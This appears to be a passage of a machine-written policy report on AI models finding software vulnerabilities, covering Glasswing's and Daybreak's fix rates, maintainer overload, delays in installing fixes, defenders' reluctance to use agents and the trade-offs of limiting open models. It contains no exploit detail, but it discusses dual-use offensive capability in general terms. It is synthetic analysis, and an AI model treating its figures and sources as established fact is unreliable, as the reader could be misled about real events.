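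Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. Some of the reports were recent, and some of the unchecked ones may be wrong. But maintainers were already struggling in May, when several told Anthropic they had too little time and some asked it to send reports more slowly. The company said then that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, but that figure presumably leaves out slow cases that nobody had fixed yet.

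The head start didn't last long. About seven months after Glasswing began, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matches a newer Mythos model on cyber ranges. At that point, seven in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects had no known fix. Skill on a cyber range isn't the same as skill at finding flaws in source code, and many of the unfixed flaws are minor. Even so, early access helps defenders only to the extent that they can fix flaws before attackers get comparable models.

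### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has a branch for open-source software, Patch the Planet, that puts more human effort into each flaw. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), security engineers review findings before maintainers see them and then help fix the flaws, because "discovery alone does not protect users". OpenAI reported that more than 30 projects had agreed to take part by the summer.

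Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) gives the results of the first week, in June. The security company cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers. Working with 19 projects, they found hundreds of bugs, filed 51 issues (public reports of problems) and submitted 64 pull requests (proposed code changes). Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* adds that 19 of the 51 issues had already been fixed.

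That is 37% in about a week, compared with 12% for Glasswing's open-source reports after several months. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Trail of Bits chose projects whose maintainers had agreed to cooperate, and an issue may be easier to fix than a serious flaw. Staffing probably matters as much as the choice of projects. With at least two dozen engineers, 64 pull requests works out at no more than two or three each for the week. The models found hundreds of bugs, but turning them into proposed fixes still took a lot of skilled labour.

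Daybreak also includes Codex Security, a commercial tool that lets organisations search their own code for flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* reports that by June the tool had scanned 30,000 codebases, and that more than 500,000 of its findings, about 17 per codebase, had been "automatically determined to be fixed". That total is by far the most fixes either company has announced, but it relies on automated judgements and doesn't separate serious flaws from trivial ones.

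### From 10,000 serious flaws to 442 CVEs

In May, Anthropic announced that Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 442 CVEs credited to the company by 9 November, two of which attackers had exploited. The two figures measure different things, so the gap does not mean that about 96% of the flaws were imaginary or still unfixed.

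Much of the difference probably arises because a large share of the 10,000 flaws were in products made by Anthropic's partners. That holds whether the partners found all of them, as one passage of the May update says, or Anthropic found some too, as another says. If Microsoft uses Anthropic's model to find a flaw in Windows, the CVE may well credit Microsoft's staff, and flaws in cloud services often get no CVE.

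Indirect evidence suggests that Glasswing partners found many vulnerabilities. Garrity (2026), in *The First CVE Wave*, found that CVEs rose 563% for Google's Chrome and 157% for Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, between the first months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. Both companies took part in Glasswing, but Google hadn't said which tools were responsible, and it has strong models of its own.

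The figure of 10,000 also depended on early estimates of severity. In the open-source projects, Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its findings as serious. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and agreed that 1,587 were real, but rated only 1,094 as serious. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would turn out to be serious. Maintainers have been even more sceptical. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported that, of the findings both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%.

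Disclosure delays explain some of the rest. By convention, finders keep a flaw private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner, so a flaw reported in May might not have become public until August. These delays explain less each month. Some flaws also never get a CVE. Anthropic counts 230 CVEs among its open-source findings but 503 GitHub advisories, which are separate security notices, and some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing anything.

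One difference works in the other direction, since the 442 CVEs include minor flaws and so fewer than 442 are serious. Nobody outside the project can say how much each factor contributes, because the partners' results aren't public. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the data fishy and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. Anthropic has since published a lot about the open-source flaws, but his objection still applies to the partners' share, which seems to include most of the 10,000.

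### How few fixes were there?

According to *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (Garrity, 2026), only 27 (under 2%) of 1,611 AI-found flaws with a 90-day deadline had a fix by 21 July. The deadline was close or already past for many of the 1,611.

The figure is almost certainly too low. It appears to come from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of the findings that the company has reported or plans to report. Garrity later noted that Anthropic hadn't updated the ledger between 22 May and about the end of August, so the July count probably reflects the situation in May, when most of the deadlines were still far off. The count missed some fixes even then, since Anthropic mentioned 75 for serious flaws alone in its 22 May update.

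The same problem affects the November analysis by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. VulnCheck counted 202 entries marked as fixed in September and 217 in November, and concluded that Glasswing had produced 15 more fixes in two months. But the running total on Anthropic's dashboard rose by 208 over the same period, from 421 to 629. Cornelißen explains that the dashboard includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to the report. Anthropic has to look for some of those fixes itself, partly with Claude, so its total could contain mistakes, but it is still the better guide to how many flaws were fixed.

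Even the better number is small. While maintainers fixed 208 flaws, the models added 11,813 possible ones, or about 57 for every fix.

VulnCheck also takes the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people find the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as an entry that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. More than a fifth of the 7,349 entries were therefore repeats from a single searcher. This supports the suspicion that copies of similar models keep finding the same flaws, although the repeats may also reflect poor sorting, since one mistake in a program can cause several different crashes.

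Duplicate reports also wasted maintainers' time. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in early October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. A month later, it lowered the count to 3,225 because many were duplicates. Maintainers had apparently received well over a thousand reports that repeated other Anthropic findings.

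Flaws that someone else had already fixed seem to be much rarer. Garrity found 18 flaws that a maintainer had fixed before Anthropic reported them. These are the closest thing in the ledger to true bug collisions, but the count covers only flaws whose details Anthropic had published by September.

### A maker that can pay

Microsoft's monthly releases show how sharply a wealthy software maker can increase fixes to its own code. Hinton reports Cisco Talos's counts of the flaws Microsoft announced on its regular patch days, which averaged about 100 a month before June 2026, then reached 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Its output of fixes therefore grew about fourteenfold. Attackers had already exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October ones.

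The counts show that the pace of fixing flaws can increase. They don't show how good the fixes are or how many flaws Microsoft has found but not yet fixed, so its backlog could be growing too. Talos judges that large makers can handle the pressure for now, while open-source projects are being flooded.

Anthropic saw a similar contrast between its customers and open-source maintainers. In the three weeks after it released Claude Security, a tool for companies that want to search their own code, those companies used it to fix more than 2,100 flaws. By then, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to ownership. A company that finds a flaw in its own code can tell an employee to fix it the same day, whereas an outsider has to persuade a volunteer that the flaw is real and then wait for a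 fix. The contrast also looks larger than it is because the 2,100 include flaws of every severity.

### The people who read the reports

On 30 July, the organisation behind the public register held an online meeting about AI and flaw discovery. More than 700 people from 70 countries signed up. The published notes, CVE Program (2026), probably give the fullest account so far of what handling the flood of reports is like.

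Some participants said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. Triage had become the main bottleneck, and burnout was widespread. Several said that obviously bad AI reports were disappearing, but that the ones replacing them were harder to deal with because wrong reports now looked as professional as correct ones. Stig Palmquist, who works with the Perl programming community, complained that a real flaw is hard to spot in pages of generated text. Ken Williams of the software company Broadcom described finding a flaw internally and then receiving the same one from outsiders months later, which means somebody still has to check that the two match.

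The survey at the meeting was informal, and overworked people may have been more likely to attend. Still, most researchers who look for flaws said that automation had saved them work, while open-source maintainers reported little reduction in manual effort. This difference makes sense because AI had made reports quicker to write, but the people who received them still had to judge them.

Blocking the most prolific senders wouldn't solve the problem. Garrity quotes Madison Oliver Ficorilli of GitHub, who said in the spring that no single reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the rise in reports there, and no single project for more than about 7%. The rise must therefore have come from at least 34 reporters, and probably many more. This is some of the better evidence that AI has increased the number of people finding flaws, though it covers only those who report them.

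Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, asked the companies that depend on open-source software to contribute experts and finished fixes as well as reports. Others at the meeting wanted every report to include a working demonstration and a test. These requests would move work back to the people who find flaws and slow them down, which may not be a bad thing when maintainers already can't keep up.

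Cornelißen runs a small search project that checks every finding and attaches evidence maintainers can follow before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed about 80% of its 120 findings in 15 projects. Cornelißen has an interest in the comparison with Glasswing, and 120 careful reports are much easier to handle than 5,000. Still, the result suggests that maintainers will fix flaws when the reports are good and few enough.

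### Fixes written by AI

If people can't write fixes fast enough, AI could write them too. In the tests described earlier, agents often repaired a flaw once somebody had described it, but strict checks showed that many of the repairs broke something else. There is little evidence on how well this works in real software.

At the July meeting, Chris Nims of Capital One, a large American bank, described a system in which AI writes fixes and the bank frequently releases new versions of its software. People reviewed all the fixes, and about 80% needed no changes. Nims added that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than it would take to fix it. For a bank working on its own code, fixing every flaw may therefore take less time than deciding which ones to fix.

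This is one company's estimate, and a fix that needed no changes may not have held up in use. Williams warned at the same meeting that AI can identify a real flaw and still recommend a poor fix. Participants also said that trust in AI-written fixes was falling and that incomplete ones took extra work.

Even when 80% of AI-written fixes work, reviewing them all and rewriting the failures limits the time saved. Suppose a programmer needs four hours to write a fix and half an hour to review one. Writing and reviewing 100 fixes by hand takes 450 hours. If AI writes them all, people spend 50 hours on review and 80 hours rewriting the 20 that fail, for a total of 130 hours. They can then handle about 3.5 times as many flaws. If every AI-written fix were perfect but people still reviewed them all, they could handle nine times as many. Microsoft's output rose fourteenfold, so even with perfect fixes,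 a maker in that position would need to add reviewers, shorten reviews or release some fixes without review.

Skipping review is risky in popular software, because a single fix that protects every customer can also break every customer's system. Software makers therefore have a good reason to release fixes slowly.

Open-source maintainers face a further difficulty because the code they review may come from a stranger, whereas a bank's reviewer knows that a colleague's system produced the fix. Trail of Bits reported how many pull requests its engineers submitted in the first week of Patch the Planet, but the number that maintainers eventually accepted would be better evidence of whether AI-written fixes can ease their workload.

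### Why the US database stopped analysing every flaw

A CVE entry gives a flaw a number and a description, and often little else. The US National Vulnerability Database, which the standards agency NIST runs, adds details that software can read, such as a severity score, the type of mistake and the affected products. Many companies use these details to work out which of their systems need a fix.

In April 2026, NIST stopped adding these details to every entry. The agency said submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. But the register gained roughly 18,000 entries in 2020 and 47,801 in 2025, so submissions probably rose to 263% of their old level, an increase of 163%. Even that increase was too much for the staff, who analysed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, almost 6,000 fewer than the register gained. NIST set aside about 29,000 entries from its backlog, which the security newsletter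 Resilient Cyber says are now marked "Not Scheduled". At the 2025 pace, analysing them would take about eight months.

Years of ordinary growth had already overwhelmed the database before NIST's decision, so AI probably wasn't the main cause. The decision came in the month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, when the register was growing only about 40% faster than a year before. The later surge makes it hard to see how NIST could reverse the decision, because October 2026 alone brought nearly five months' work at the 2025 pace.

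AI could do some of this analysis, and participants at the July meeting said it already helped them write descriptions and fill in missing details. It is less reliable at the judgements that users of the database depend on. Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University presented research in which models were better at recognising vulnerable code than at naming the exact type of mistake. Erick Galinkin of the chip maker Nvidia said models tend to exaggerate severity when asked for a score directly. They may do better if they assess each part of the scoring formula separately, so better methods could reduce the need for people here.

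Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said that when the details are poor, companies can't tell which of their products contain the flawed component, and their staff have to work it out by hand. Thousands of organisations therefore have to do work that a central database used to do once, and many of them have nobody to do it.

### What more computing power can speed up

With enough computing power, a company can search more code, reproduce more crashes, and draft more reports and fixes. It is less clear whether computing power also lets it check more findings. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, so skipping their check and sending everything to the maintainers might seem reasonable.

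Anthropic now offers to send vulnerability reports straight from its model to open-source projects that opt in. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company was "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to confirm its findings, having reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000. But the 94% counted as real includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because ordinary users can't trigger them, so a real finding can still waste a maintainer's time. When the service sent reports to curl, the team confirmed only a small minority as security flaws. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with confirmed serious flaws, which excludes the ones that most need help.

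Better models will probably reduce this problem, since they can learn a project's own rules about what counts as a flaw. Deana O'Meara of Nvidia told the July meeting that giving a model a project's security documents already improves its findings. Other tasks depend more on authority than skill, because somebody has to accept the change, release the new version and take responsibility if it fails. O'Meara said that with so many flaws, even finding the right team for each one is hard at a large company. Daniel Larson of CISA described flaws in abandoned projects that have no team. Those projects have nobody to publish a fix, even if a model writes a perfect one.

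Money still helps with all of this. Microsoft can hire reviewers and order its teams to act, and Anthropic can pay more security firms. Adding maintainers takes longer, even with money, because a newcomer has to learn the code and earn the project's trust before reviewing fixes. The side with more resources therefore still has a strong position in software with a wealthy owner. In open-source software maintained by a few volunteers, attackers and defenders can both find flaws much faster than before, but the number of fixes depends on how many hours the volunteers have.

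## What happens to organisations that are small or slow to install fixes?

A released fix protects nobody until someone installs it. Microsoft writes a Windows fix once, but every organisation that runs Windows on its own machines has to let it install, and may want to test it first. At this stage the defenders are numerous and mostly small. DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), Britain's official survey, estimates that 43% of businesses noticed a breach or attack within a year. That is about 612,000 businesses out of roughly 1.4 million. Only 34% had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, which leaves about 940,000 without one.

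| Share of UK organisations with | All businesses | Medium businesses | Large businesses | Charities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A policy to install updates within 14 days | 34% | 56% | 73% | 20% |
| A second login step besides the password | 47% | 79% | 90% | 38% |
| A list of their most important systems and data | 29% | 59% | 70% | 29% |
| Staff training in the past year | 19% | 54% | 84% | 17% |

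A firm's policy doesn't always match how quickly it installs fixes, since some firms without one have automatic updates switched on and others probably ignore theirs. But even among large businesses, more than a quarter hadn't set a two-week limit for installing fixes.

### Why attackers left weak firms alone

In the previous edition of this survey, 32% of businesses had a two-week policy. The rise to 34% is small enough to be chance. Murphy and Stone infer from the earlier figure that many company leaders either don't expect an attack or don't expect it to cost much.

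Spending little on security was a reasonable bet for most firms, because trained attackers were scarce and finding out which small firms were worth robbing cost more than it brought in. A year without an attack gave a firm no reason to raise its security budget, and firms tend to spend more only after an attacker has got in.

Murphy and Stone argue that AI undermines the bet in two ways. First, an agent can do much of the work in an attack that used to keep a skilled person busy, and people without training can direct one. A firm that wasn't worth a week of an expert's time may now be worth attacking. Second, AI hides the habits by which investigators recognise attackers, so fear of prison deters fewer people.

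The second is time. Public notices of flaws used to contain too little detail for most attackers to use, which gave slow organisations time to install fixes. One of the two authors found that he could exploit several serious published flaws within hours using Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024. A firm that takes years to match today's best defenders may therefore still be too slow by then.

Waiting for an attack before spending on security also becomes riskier. If many firms are attacked at once, they will all try to hire the same few security specialists, and old systems take years to replace even with enough staff. Equifax, the American credit reporting agency, had spent two years on a plan to modernise its security before attackers breached it, and had still missed several of the plan's main aims.

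The Equifax breach began with a flaw in Apache Struts, a toolkit for building websites, announced on 6 March 2017. Equifax's staff installed the fix within days but missed one old web application. The attack began on 13 May, and the company took 76 days to notice it and shut the application down. By then the intruders had taken the records of about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had found eight weaknesses in how Equifax installed fixes, and had recommended automatic tools and a complete inventory of its systems. Equifax had a security executive, an IT department and regular audits, so an organisation that is slow to install fixes needn't be small.

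Murphy and Stone's other main case is WannaCry, an attack that spread by itself from computer to computer in 2017. It locked files on hundreds of thousands of machines and caused more than $4 billion in losses. Microsoft had released the fix about two months earlier.

Both cases show how much damage installing a fix late or incompletely can do. But investigators traced the Equifax breach to China and WannaCry to North Korea, so the cases don't show that small attackers are the danger. For that claim, Murphy and Stone rely on reasoning about costs and on tests of what models can do.

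The British survey didn't find the sharp rise in attacks predicted in August 2025. Between August and December of that year, the share of businesses reporting any breach or attack in the previous 12 months was the same as a year earlier, and the share reporting ransomware had fallen from 3% to 1%. The median business put the cost of its most disruptive incident at £0, and only one in 20 put it above £4,000. Most incidents were phishing, in which attackers send fraudulent messages to trick people, so faster updates would have made little difference to them.

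On those figures, neglecting security still cost most British firms little at the end of 2025. But firms can only report attacks they notice, and small firms are the least likely to look for them. The interviews also ended months before criminals started using the free attack programs of 2026. If the next edition follows the usual timetable, it will be the first that can properly test the prediction.

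### How long installation takes

Each year, the telecoms company Verizon studies breaches and how fast organisations fix flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that the study's more than 13,000 organisations completely fixed 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. The organisations partly fixed another 58% of the flaws and left 16% untouched (Blizine, 2026).

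A larger workload explains much of the decline. The median organisation had 11 of these flaws to fix in 2024 and 16 in 2025. If the overall percentages held for that organisation, it completely fixed about four each year, but the number left unfinished rose from about seven to about 12.

Installing a fix on most of a firm's computers can still leave the firm exposed, because an attacker may need only one machine that was missed. If each of a firm's 20 computers has a 95% chance of having received a fix, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 have it is only 36%. Attackers breached Equifax through a system that had missed a fix.

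Qualys, a security company that supplied data to Verizon, counts each flaw on each machine as a separate case. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% a year earlier, and that 9% had no prospect of a fix in the near future. The median time from detecting a case to closing it stayed at nine days. That is much shorter than Verizon's 43 days, probably because Verizon measures the time until the last machine is fixed.

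Organisations had more to fix, but they weren't working more slowly. Cases rose by 78% in a year, to 527 million. Over four years, the number still open after 28 days grew from 31 million to 184 million, even though the share fell from about 45% to 35%. Some of this growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines. Abbasi concludes that only automatic repair, which Qualys sells, can close the gap.

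AI attackers probably had little to do with these results. Verizon's data end in October 2025, as CPO Magazine points out, and suggest organisations were already struggling to keep up before the AI developments of 2026.

Fixes take longer still when flaws with no known attacks are included. The Cyentia Institute, a research company, measured hundreds of organisations over a year and found that they typically closed about 10% of their open flaws each month. A later study in the same series, described by GRC Outlook, found a rate of about 15% among some 500 organisations. At these rates, if every open flaw had the same chance of being closed, half of today's flaws would remain after four to seven months, and 14% to 28% after a year. In practice, better-run organisations fix the dangerous flaws first.

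The share of open flaws that firms closed hardly varied with firm size in either study. Large firms have more staff but also more machines, so their money doesn't seem to buy them a faster clean-up. The studies compared different firms, not the same firm before and after a surge, so they don't show that a firm's capacity grows whenever its workload does. If a firm learns of 100 new flaws a month and closes 15% of its open flaws each month, its backlog settles at about 670. If 200 arrive each month and it still closes 15%, the backlog settles at about 1,330, but the staff must then close 200 flaws a month. If they can manage only 100, the backlog grows without limit.

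Having few computers can even be an advantage. An older study by SecurityScorecard, which rates organisations' security, examined the internet-facing systems of 1.6 million organisations. Organisations with ten or fewer open flaws took about a month to fix half of them, while those with hundreds took a year.

### Being faster than the attackers

How much would speed help? VulnCheck's figures on the flaws that attackers newly exploited in the first half of 2026 allow a rough answer.

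| How long an organisation takes to install each fix | Share of these flaws attacked first |
|---|---|
| A year | 70% |
| A month | 38% |
| No time at all | 23% |

The calculation assumes that a fix comes out when the flaw is published. Cutting the delay in installing fixes from a year to a month would put the organisation ahead of attackers on another 32% of the flaws, while cutting it from a month to nothing would add only 15%. The slowest organisations therefore have the most to gain from installing fixes sooner, which they can do without AI.

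The table counts flaws, but some, such as the React flaw, matter far more than others. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* looked at 52 such high-profile flaws and found that organisations fixed 88% of them, or about 46, more slowly than attackers exploited them. Attackers exploited half of the 52 before the public knew of them, so no customer could have installed a fix in time. That leaves about 20 of the 46 in which faster installation might have helped. Against flaws that are exploited that early, a firm needs protection that doesn't depend on the fix, such as keeping the vulnerable system off the internet.

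### Why defenders hesitate to use agents

If attackers' agents can break in within hours, defenders could let their own agents install fixes just as quickly. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, a September 2026 post by David Chismon, explains why they mostly don't. It begins with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face only technical problems and defenders only political ones. An attacker can find out whether an exploit works, for example, by trying it.

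Defenders have different problems, which Heaton (2026), a technology consultant, explains using the agency's examples in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*. Somebody has to approve the money to replace an old server, agree a time when systems can go down for updates, or allow a firewall change when nobody is sure what it will break. Heaton adds that an AI product can't take the blame if the shop floor stops working.

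A firm can have good reason to refuse an agent that installs fixes without asking, even if it reduces break-ins. If the agent installs 500 fixes a year and one in 200 stops a service at a cost of £20,000, the outages cost £50,000 a year. If it also cuts the yearly chance of a £500,000 break-in from 10% to 4%, it saves an average of £30,000 a year, so the firm is better off without it. The agent pays for itself only if fewer than about one fix in 330 goes wrong. A criminal whose agent crashes the target usually loses only a few dollars and can try another victim.

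That comparison shifts in the agent's favour as agents become more reliable and break-ins more common. If the chance of a break-in without the agent rose to 20% and the agent still cut it to 4%, the same error-prone agent would save £80,000 and be worth having. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Chismon expects attacks to grow in the meantime.

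Agents that only read and report are a safer place to start. Murphy and Stone suggest using AI to keep an up-to-date list of a company's machines, which might have revealed Equifax's forgotten application, and to rule out flaws in features the company doesn't use. They also expect defenders to eventually gain a decisive advantage in spotting intruders, because a company can watch all of its own network. But networks differ, so each company has to pay to fit such a system to its own and to keep the models running.

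Few small organisations seem ready to use AI for defence. In the British survey, 21% of businesses had adopted AI tools, and 45% considered AI irrelevant to them. Most of the organisations interviewed in depth said they didn't use it for defence.

### Letting a provider install the fixes

A small organisation can also hand the work to someone else. If it uses accounting software that runs on the maker's servers, the maker installs the fix and the customer may never hear of it. Murphy and Stone, who are otherwise pessimistic, say that cloud services get fixes much faster than software on a customer's own machines. DSIT and the Home Office found that 48% of businesses paid an outside company to look after their security. The share was 64% among small firms and 70% among medium ones. One construction firm said that its provider searches for flaws and fixes them.

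Automatic updates have a similar effect for software that stays on the customer's machines. In May 2026 the NCSC warned of a coming "patch wave", a rush of fixes for flaws found with AI. SQ Magazine reports that the NCSC advised organisations to install updates by default and to switch on automatic updates, including for devices with built-in software. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* adds that organisations updating systems by hand should start with those exposed to the internet and work inwards.

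Moving to a shared provider is probably the best answer to the trailing-edge argument, because it puts a large defender between the attackers and many small ones, but it also concentrates the risk. If 1,000 small firms each have a 5% chance of a break-in every year, they can expect 50 break-ins a year in total. If they all move to one provider with a 1% yearly chance of a break-in that reaches every customer, the average falls to ten a year, but in one year out of a hundred, all 1,000 firms are hit at once. The provider is also a far more valuable target than any of its customers, so its chance of a break-in may rise above 1%.

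Customers can't easily judge which providers to trust. Only 15% of British businesses review the risks their immediate suppliers pose. One medium-sized business told the survey's interviewers it had pointed out that a new customer database lacked a second login step, but bought it anyway.

Some organisations can't update their systems at all. A large manufacturer said that its machines depend on old software that wouldn't meet the government's basic security standard. Other systems contain components that the customer can't update. After researchers disclosed the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL in 2014, makers of web servers and browsers fixed their products quickly, but owners of industrial controllers that contained the same code had to wait for the controller's maker to supply a fix. Murphy and Stone write that this took weeks, and that the fix never came if the maker had gone out of business.

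### Do basic precautions still work?

The NCSC advises that, for most organisations, fixing known flaws and controlling who can log in matter more than worrying about zero-days. This comes from its guidance on using AI to look for flaws, summarised in Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. Finding more flaws can make an organisation less safe if it has no process for handling them. AI-assisted attacks rose in the autumn, but the attackers used nothing new, and the agency titled its advice *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*.

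The Russian-speaking attacker behind the firewall break-ins usually moved on when a target had better defences. This is encouraging for any one firm but less so for firms as a group, because some of the benefit of better defences comes from diverting the attacker to another firm. When an attempt took days, an attacker might have given up after several failures, but an AI agent can work through a long list of other firms for very little money.

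About 24% of British businesses say they have controls in all five areas of Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security standard, and 5% say they hold the certificate. The share that requires a second login step for at least some systems rose from 40% to 47% in a year, mainly because the smallest firms improved. Cost remains an obstacle even to simple measures. One small health and social care business surveyed said it couldn't find £18,000 for new computers. In November, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that uncovers old weaknesses.

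### Britain's Cyber Shield

The British government also wants to pool defence nationally. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes a plan for AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. "Red" agents would probe systems for ways in while "blue" agents defended them. The organisations that own the systems would stay in control.

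According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, the system's agents would need to explain themselves, make changes safely, cooperate securely across organisations, and find and repair flaws automatically. They would also share what they learn, scan important British networks from outside, and take national measures such as blocking a malicious website. Some automatic scanning of British networks already exists, but fully automatic repair does not. The NCSC admits that parts of the plan need significant research progress, and it has set no timetable.

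Sharing warnings about attacks could help especially against large numbers of attackers. If hundreds of them use the same few tools, the first organisation to recognise an attack could warn all the others within seconds. Warnings would help less against attackers whose methods all differ, and they wouldn't help an organisation that can't act on them.

Security companies gave the plan a cautious welcome. Michael Adjej of Illumio said that old equipment and slow patching would prevent most of the organisations concerned from defending themselves at machine speed, and that public bodies might not be able to afford to do so. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked what would happen to a national scanner's findings, since somebody has to act on them. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse, which tests clients' defences, said that the weaknesses he sees are often poor passwords and settings, not outdated software,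 and that an agent wouldn't flag many of them. These companies all sell security products or services, but the NCSC largely agrees with them. Peter Haigh, its deputy technology chief, wrote that the plan "faces significant delivery challenges".

Small organisations would also be late to benefit. The first tests will involve government and critical sectors, and the agency hopes to develop versions that could be sold more widely afterwards. A hospital or power company might therefore get the shield some years before a dental practice could buy it, and the practice would still need someone to replace its old computers.

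## Would limiting open models or helping defenders first change the balance?

Small organisations can install fixes sooner or move to a shared provider, but neither step changes how many people can attack them. AI companies and governments have more influence over that number because they help decide who gets a capable model and when.

| Proposal | Intended effect on attackers | Likely effect on defenders |
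|---|---|---|
| Limiting the release of open-weight models | Fewer newcomers with a capable model | Some lose a useful tool |
| Early access for chosen defenders | None, but attackers find fewer unfixed flaws later | More time to find and fix flaws |
| Funding for maintainers | None directly | More people to check reports and write fixes |
| Liability for makers of insecure products | None directly | Makers gain a financial reason to prevent flaws |
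| A national clearinghouse for reports of flaws | None directly | Less duplicated work and clearer priorities |

Only limits on release would directly reduce the number of capable attackers. The other measures might do so indirectly, if more attacks failed and some criminals gave up.

### The case for and against limiting release

Nobody can recall a published model or monitor what people do with their copies, whereas a developer that holds a model back can still publish it later if it turns out to be harmless. The developer therefore has to get the decision right before release, but current tests aren't good enough for that. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang adds that government bodies have recognised limits on release as one of the strongest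 safeguards, but that there is no clear procedure for using them.

The main objection to limiting open models is that other developers will publish anyway. Suppose five developers could each publish a comparable model, and each would do so after two years on average, independently and with the same chance every month. The first model would then appear after about five months on average. If one developer promised never to publish, the average wait would rise only to six months. Four of the five would have to promise for it to reach two years.

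Governments can't easily force such an agreement. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that US chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained. China's rules for public AI services also don't give the government power to recall copies held abroad.

Limiting open models also takes tools away from defenders. Supporters of open release argue that it lets more people work together to examine software and find its flaws. Zhang doubts that this will be enough, because defenders can't yet trust AI tools in the systems that attackers most want to reach.

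Governments have tried to control hacking tools before and had to scale the attempt back. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes how the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, added software for breaking into computers to its list in 2013. Researchers and companies objected that the rule hindered routine work, such as sharing information about flaws across borders and running international bug bounties. The US declined to adopt the rule as written, and the members later narrowed it. Happe and colleagues still expect AI agents to favour attackers in the short term, partly because using them takes so little skill.

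### Whom does withholding a model delay?

Withholding an AI model delays only the people who can't get something similar another way. Commey works out who those people are using a mathematical model with three groups: sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised gangs; opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is cheap and easy to get; and a large, scattered population of defenders. The developer in this model can control access itself, give chosen defenders a head start before publishing, publish at once with safeguards, or publish with few restrictions.

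If the developer withholds its model, sophisticated attackers may steal it, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign equivalent. Defenders can look for substitutes too, but usually have fewer options. Let λ be the rate at which members of a group find an adequate substitute. The chance that a member still has none after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). If the model is equally useful to everyone, publishing it at that point gives the group, on average, this fraction of the model's full value.

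Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. Opportunists hardly look for substitutes, so their rate is close to zero.

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Gain from publication after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 39% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | Almost 100% |

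Publishing a model therefore helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated attackers, which is a good argument against withholding one just to keep it from a rival state. But opportunists gain the most, and they are the newcomers whose numbers might outweigh a defender's resources.

To compare the four policies, Commey also assigns values to the harm attackers do, the benefits of access and the drawback of being unable to recall a model. With the baseline values, a head start for defenders scores slightly higher than immediate publication with safeguards. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values. Immediate publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and publication with few restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they aren't probabilities. With wider ranges, permanent control was best in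 32.3% of combinations and immediate publication with safeguards in 33.4%.

Permanent control was best in only 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, but in 38.2% of those in the highest quarter. So the case for withholding open models becomes much stronger if they do turn many amateurs into effective attackers.

### What if the assumptions are wrong?

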